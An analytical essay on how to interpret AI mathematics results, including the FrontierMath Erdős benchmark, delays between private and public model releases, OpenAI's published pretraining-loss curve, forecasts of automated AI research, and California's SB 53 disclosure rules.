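Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, to choose the most interesting and difficult ones still open in August 2026. He chose 65 problems, containing 68 separate conjectures, from 652 open ones. They include the Erdős–Straus conjecture, about writing 4/*n* as a sum of three fractions with numerator 1, and the question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Bloom chose only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

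A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and the program Comparator checked the result. The model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could use a computer algebra system and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on 1 September. The only model to solve any of the 68 problems was a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which the public could not yet use. It solved two (3%). Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

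If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, solving two would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10% (the exact 95% interval), and solving none would be compatible with a rate as high as 5%. The two scores alone therefore don't establish that Astra is better than the others. If Astra and one equally good rival had solved two conjectures between them, Astra would have solved both about a quarter of the time.

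Later runs make luck a much less likely explanation. Epoch AI gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved the same two conjectures every time. The other four models had all failed at both. Astra also solved three more conjectures in the extra attempts.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every subset of *n* whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2^*n*? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
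| 74 | Can a network that is almost two-colourable need infinitely many colours, however strict "almost" is? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Does the number of primes dividing the sums of pairs from *n* numbers grow faster than log *n*? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Does every fractional growth rate in a certain range occur for some forbidden network? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

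Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) have the required property. Mathematicians had also found sets whose largest number was only about 0.22 times 2^*n*. Erdős conjectured that this fraction could not shrink to zero. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes.

Adamczewski and Bloom exclude that solution from the official score because of a pricing mistake. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the test harness used Sol's, which were about half as high. As a result, the official run in which Astra solved problem 1 cost $405 at real prices, which was over the limit, and the failed runs cost up to $572 each. Excluding the solution was fair to the other models, but Astra had planned its work around a budget display that overstated how much it had left.

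The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions, at over $44,000 each. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures solved none of them. Spending more produced more solutions, but at this level of spending Astra still could not solve most of the problems.

Training on published solutions had not affected the results by 29 October. Epoch AI (2026) notes on its results page that all the published training cutoffs for the models it had tested were in June or earlier, before anyone had solved any of these conjectures.

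### Why Astra scored 98% on one test and 3% on another

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. A month earlier, the company had announced ten celebrated results from an internal version. Both reports can be true alongside a score of 3% on another mathematics test, although that score would have been hard to predict from them alone.

| Evidence | Version of Astra | Problems | What counted | Result |
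|---|---|---|---|---|
| August announcement | Internal | Open; announced after the model solved them | A written proof, also formalised in Lean | 10 solved; number tried unknown |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Run in OpenAI's research environment or through its paid service | Hard, with known answers | The right final answer | 98% |
| First Proof, third batch | Released | Solved but unpublished | A written proof that referees accepted | 7 of 10 |
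| FrontierMath Erdős | Pre-release | Open; chosen for difficulty and interest | A Lean proof within $300 | 2 of 68 |

Most of the gap between 98% and 3% is probably due to the difference in problems. The Tier 4 problems all have known solutions, whereas specialists have tried and failed for decades to solve many of the Erdős problems. Other models show a similar gap. In OpenAI's published comparison, Sol scored 83% on Tier 4 and both Claude Fable models scored 88%, but all three scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős. A high Tier 4 score therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether a model can solve a famous open problem.

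OpenAI also reported the best score at any effort setting. Astra's exact figure was 97.6%, consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41.

The ten August results are even easier to reconcile with a 3% success rate. A model that solves 2 out of every 68 problems would solve ten out of about 340. Given the uncertainty in the 3%, the number of problems could be anywhere from about 100 to 2,800, a range that includes the rumoured 500.

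Bloom also selected his problems after AI companies had already worked through many of the Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Astra's August results included counterexamples that resolved two more, so those two could not appear in a set of open problems. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems as significant as the ones he chose. Adding five solved problems to the 68 conjectures would have raised the share solved by AI from 3% to about 10%, if Astra could have solved all five. The benchmark is therefore a harder test than the list the companies started with, because it measures progress only on the problems that were left.

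The average August solution cost about $200 at Sol's prices, or nearly $400 at Astra's, so it would have exceeded the $300 limit before the model wrote any Lean. Epoch AI's extra attempts raised the number of solutions from two to five, which suggests that the budget and the single try explain only part of the low score.

Nobody knows how much the Lean requirement lowered the score. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, largely because it used a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model could find an equally good argument for one of the 68 conjectures and run out of money while formalising it. Specialists could check the failed runs for correct arguments, but that would bring back the refereeing that Lean was supposed to avoid.

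Astra may also have changed between the tests. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether the August version, the pre-release version and the released model had the same weights. The other differences between the tests are large enough to account for the scores even if the versions were much the same.

Astra has also done unusually well on other tests of mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks. But Astra's score on the same benchmark can depend heavily on its harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models explore unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reported 99.9% with its own harness, which changed two settings.

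Comparing Astra's 2.9% in September with the 2.5% reported in May would miss most of the progress between them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reported the earlier figure, saying that an agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in Lean for a few hundred dollars per problem. That set consisted of whatever volunteers had translated into Lean, including variants and parts of problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom regard only four of the original problems as unambiguously resolved.

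### The price of a controlled test

Tests of public models soon lag behind what the strongest private models can do. First Proof finished running its third batch on 5 October. The next day, before First Proof's referees had met to grade the answers, OpenAI published 372 entries from an internal model newer than the one tested. Leech and colleagues note that the apparent proofs cover 90 problems (18%) from an AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, though OpenAI chose which problems to try and published only what worked.

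Public models also change quickly. By 17 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher than its predecessor on a general index of AI ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). First Proof plans its next batch for January 2027, so a mathematician choosing a tool in December had careful measurements of a model that its maker had already replaced.

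The tests also use too few problems to measure success rates precisely. Astra's score of seven out of ten in October is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. Measuring a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 problems. First Proof used 30 referees for four systems and ten problems, so 100 problems would require about 300 referees at the same workload. Proofs written in Lean don't need referees, but there would still be too few problems. Measuring a 3% rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,100 problems, and Bloom's whole website had only 652 open ones.

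Sampling less famous problems would make more problems available for testing. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures drawn at random from recent papers, which also removes the influence of one expert's taste. A success rate on such conjectures would be more useful to most working mathematicians than Bloom's 68, but it would be a weaker guide to the chance of another result like the disproof of Erdős's first serious problem.

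## How private models affect estimates of AI progress

The "state of the art" in AI mathematics can mean what the best existing model can do or what users can do with the models available to them. In July 2025, these differed widely. The best public model, used with a generous harness, averaged 13 of 42 points on that year's Olympiad, while two companies had private systems that earned 35.

Confusing what released models can do with what unreleased models can do leads to errors in both directions. A teacher who read about the gold medals might have stopped setting Olympiad problems as homework, although her students' chatbots would have failed most of them. A government official trying to anticipate what AI could soon do might have tested every product on sale and concluded that a gold-medal score was years away, when two companies had already achieved one.

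The best existing model, public or private, scores at least as high as any public model, but the products on sale may score lower than a private model because the company may never sell that model or may sell a weaker version.

Many well-known trend lines use only public models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, charts the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time people need to do them. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* points out that the chart covers only publicly available models. METR estimates that this length doubles every seven months. If a company's private models are four months ahead of its products, they can handle tasks about one and a half times as long (2^(4/7)).

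### How long the public waited

The table gives the delay between the announcement of a private result and the first comparable release.

| Announcement | First comparable release | Delay | Was it the same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 20 December 2024 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 117 days | No, as OpenAI confirmed |
| Olympiad gold, 19 and 21 July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | About four months | No, a different company made it |
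| Ten results from an internal Astra, 1 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 33 days | Same name, but possibly different weights |
| Navier–Stokes model, 8 September 2026 | Possibly GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 70 days if so, otherwise at least 88 by 5 December | Unconfirmed |

How long public models took to match the private systems' Olympiad result depends on what counts as comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as the private systems in the month of the contest, with a new harness and some hints. DeepSeek's model is a better match for those systems because it also came close to Google's on 30 other problems.

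The 33-day figure for Astra slightly understates the wait for most people. On 3 September OpenAI released the model only to a limited set of organisations and promised it to ChatGPT subscribers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, also describes a release that started with businesses. OpenAI had also slowed the release to test whether Astra was dangerous in cyberattacks, so part of the wait was unrelated to mathematics.

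The last row is the hardest to fill in because OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it has released the Navier–Stokes model. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and on 8 September called it "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The obvious candidate for a released version is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as a new frontier model for users' hardest projects. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) guesses from the labels on an OpenAI chart that the Navier–Stokes model was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared its pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

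The Navier–Stokes model could also be GPT-6.1 Astra or a newer internal model. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped it after it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. The chart that gw used also has a separate point for an internal model beyond GPT-6.2 Astra. So the Navier–Stokes model may be on sale as GPT-6.2 Astra, or it may still be private.

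These four cases show that delays of one to four months have happened, but they can't establish a typical delay, let alone a trend. Astra's delay was the most recent of the three completed ones and also the shortest, but if delays varied at random, the latest of three would be the shortest a third of the time.

The table also leaves out models that companies never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, or never announced, because they have no delay to record. But it also omits the many models that companies released without first announcing a result from them, and including those would shorten the average. Even for the models in the table, the delay understates how far ahead the company was, because the company had the model before it announced anything.

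A lead can also be measured by how much better the private model is. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) compared some of Anthropic's internal models with public ones that appeared at the same dates on a METR graph. The scores differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points on an index that was rising by 29 points a year, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay took each pair to be two checkpoints of one model, so the comparison is little evidence of the company's lead when its next model is already in training.

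### What delays do to a trend

If every model reached the public four months after its maker finished it, a chart of public models would show the right speed of progress, but four months late. A changing delay distorts the speed. If the delay shrank from four months to one over a year, the public would see 15 months of private progress in 12 months, and progress would look 25% faster than it was inside the companies.

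Mixing two kinds of dates causes a similar error. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score and dates each model by its release. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026, scored about 11.5 points above o3. That is an increase of 13 points a year counting from o3's release but 9.5 counting from its announcement, even if the announced version was no better than the released one. For a consistent comparison, a forecaster would need either the release dates of both models or the dates on which both first existed.

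### GPT-5 or the Olympiad model

Forecasters disagreed in 2025 about which OpenAI model to use when judging how fast AI was improving. GPT-5, released on 7 August, scored 16 points on the Olympiad, while OpenAI's experimental model had scored 35 in July.

Before GPT-5 came out, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that it might be significantly behind OpenAI's internal models. The commenter cited Sam Altman's statement that the Olympiad model used "new research techniques we will use in future models" and that OpenAI would not release anything at that level for many months. On this view, a disappointing GPT-5 would be weak evidence of a slowdown. The commenter added that GPT-5 would still be informative if it was unexpectedly good or bad, and described it as the first model to use the new techniques, though Altman's statement doesn't say that GPT-5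 would use them.

The inference relies on OpenAI's word that a general-purpose model wrote the proofs without outside tools. It also assumes that the advantage came from techniques that would carry over to products, rather than mainly from more compute than any customer would pay for. Someone who judged by GPT-5 alone didn't need these assumptions, but had to assume that OpenAI was selling something close to its best model, which Altman had just denied.

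Later releases slightly support the commenter's view. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 Pro scored 2.8 points above o3-pro, and GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scored 4.8 points above GPT-5 Pro. One would expect this if OpenAI had been holding back better techniques in the summer. But each score has a margin of error of about two points, and OpenAI could have found the techniques behind GPT-5.2 in the autumn.

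### OpenAI's record of its training loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a rare set of measurements from inside a company. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports how well the company's base models predict text before the later stages of training. For a text of *N* tokens, the usual measure is

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token after seeing the ones before it. A model that gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next has a lower loss. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.

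*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same text, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training. Two straight lines fit the data well. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

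Other data don't support the conclusion that AI as a whole is now improving seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 was far better at mathematics. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

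Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, such as correct solutions. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Since mathematical ability can rise sharply without any change in loss, loss can presumably also fall quickly without an equal gain in ability.

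METR found that OpenAI's prediction loss broke from its trend while two broader capability indices stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with better pretraining might gain less from longer reasoning than other models do, so its lead would shrink on tests that allow long reasoning.

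Outsiders also disagree about what caused the break. gw thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in the spring of 2026 and applied the research accumulated over that time all at once. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. If AI is instead speeding up the research, the fast decline could continue or steepen. The 13 points fit both explanations, and gw doesn't claim to know which is right.

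All of these arguments depend on OpenAI's measurements being accurate. Nobody outside the company has the test text, and OpenAI concedes that there isn't much of it. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which alters the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

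Inconsistent dates can also distort estimates of progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes a chart that places models by "release or evaluation date". An unreleased model has only an evaluation date, so it appears earlier than it would if OpenAI had waited to release it. Adding it to a trend line based on release dates would make recent progress look too fast. Cotra and colleagues left the internal model out of their fit, so their factor of seven doesn't have this problem.

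OpenAI's motives make the figures somewhat more credible. Pachocki admits that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. He also wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss, which would give them a reason to make their models look weaker. They would still want their models to look stronger to investors, but they would no longer have incentives only to exaggerate. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve twelve days later. Outsiders can compare how the two curves bend, but not their levels directly, because the companies use different test texts.

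### Forecasts based on what happens inside companies

METR had much closer access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The published report includes METR's conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to identify which findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

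In *Updates from METR report*, the forecaster Tom Davidson (2026) wrote that if we take the assessment "at face value", AI is already speeding up research much more than he had expected and is improving faster. He therefore makes a "strong update" towards AI soon automating AI research completely. Forecasters who are less sure that the assessment is right should update less. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance of full automation by some date if the assessment is right and 20% if it is wrong. If she is 70% sure that it is right, her forecast should be 48%, not 60%.

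The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its views at about the same time. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 reported that all its forecasters thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company. The argument is that faster research will produce better models, which will speed up research further. This assumes that the estimate is accurate and that the speed-up will continue when the remaining work is harder to automate.

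If that estimate came from METR's assessment, a reader who has already adjusted for the assessment should adjust very little for Davidson's forecast or the AI Futures Project's.

Public data offer a partial check. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's acceleration is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index, even without internal models. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024 when it introduced reasoning models. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit later. That would undermine the claim that AI's help with research caused the acceleration, though not the measurement of the acceleration itself. A one-time gain from a new training method would also be a poor reason to expect another doubling.

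Other tests of public models also show rapid progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also bases its conclusion on public models, and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. These results don't depend on a company's private figures, but they can't show what is speeding progress up.

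Google DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its own AI progress, seeing no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, although AI wrote most of the production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

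Here the reader has to trust both the index and the company's explanation of the one result that didn't fit. The following month, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI could have sped up the research a great deal without making the index rise faster if each further gain was also becoming harder to achieve, but outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

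Google DeepMind and Anthropic may both be right about their own models. A forecaster who generalises from either company to the whole industry needs a reason to think that company is typical.

### How a forecast's rules can settle the matter

Forecasters can avoid much of this confusion by deciding in advance which evidence counts. Two sets of rules for Olympiad gold show how much this choice matters.

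Kevin Buzzard and other researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge in 2019. An AI would receive the problems in Lean and return proofs that Lean could check. It would have the same amount of time as the students and no limit on compute. The system had to be open source, public before the first day of the contest and easy to reproduce, and it could not use the internet.

Neither gold-level system of 2025 met the challenge's conditions. Both were private and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language rather than in Lean. DeepSeek published its model's weights, but four months after the contest, and that model didn't write its proofs in Lean either. The challenge's rules exclude systems that outsiders can't run, so the number of attempts OpenAI made doesn't affect whether its system qualifies.

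A market on the prediction site Manifold asked whether an AI would get gold at any IMO by the end of 2025. It grew out of a 2022 disagreement between the AI researchers Paul Christiano, who put the chance below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put it above 16%. The market would resolve to "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so a private system could count if its maker's evidence convinced one of them. It was unclear whether the Grand Challenge's open-source rule applied, because the two had agreed to the challenge's time controls "etc." without specifying what else that covered.

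A hypothetical trader in June 2025 thinks there is a 60% chance that some company will reach gold with a private model, and a 2% chance that anyone will do so with a system that meets the Grand Challenge's rules. Her answers should be this different, even though the questions sound the same. Anyone who later compares the forecasts without reading the rules will think she changed her mind.

A rule that requires an open system can leave a forecast at "no" long after AI has acquired the ability, which makes it a poor warning for someone worried about what companies can do in private. A rule that accepts private results makes the outcome depend on a company's word and gives its employees an advantage, since they may know the result before other traders. Writing separate questions about private and public models would avoid having to choose between the rules.

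### What companies must disclose by law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is one of the few laws that deal with models used only inside a company. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the public doesn't see them.

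A developer doesn't have to publish a report about a new model until it deploys the model, which means making it available to others. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year and lend it to a few mathematicians for testing without having to publish a report.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model's ability to prove theorems is not in itself such a risk. SB 53 does not require a company to announce that an internal model has solved a famous problem or, if the company does announce it, to publish the model's success rate. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to keep both the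 Navier–Stokes proof and the model that found it secret.
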